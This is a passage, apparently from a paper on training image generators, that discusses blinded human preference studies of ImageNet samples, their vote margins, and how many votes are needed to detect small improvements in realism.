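In that study, participants saw two grids of nine pictures from the same ImageNet class and chose the one with higher visual fidelity or declared a tie. Participants were not told which model had made each grid, and the left-right order was random. In comparisons between a trained model and its original, both models started from the same noise, so differences between the grids came from training rather than the noise.

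The preference for models trained on the mixture is good evidence that the large falls in FDr6 reflected better pictures. The study did not include models trained on Inception alone, so the claim that several encoders give better-looking pictures than one is supported only by automatic scores and the researchers' own view of the samples.

In Baran and colleagues' study, participants also chose the picture that better matched five real photographs of the class. Without guidance, the trained LlamaGen-L won 291 to 183 on matching the photographs and 318 to 149 on realism. These margins are far too large to be due to chance, but they are evidence for the combination of rewards and safeguards, not for the leave-one-out reward in particular.

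Small improvements are hard to confirm with human preference votes. With guidance, the trained model won 53.4% of the 219 untied votes on realism, but detecting a true preference of that size with 80% probability would take about 1,700 untied votes. Human studies will need to be larger as generators get closer to real photographs, which is also when researchers can rely least on automatic scores.
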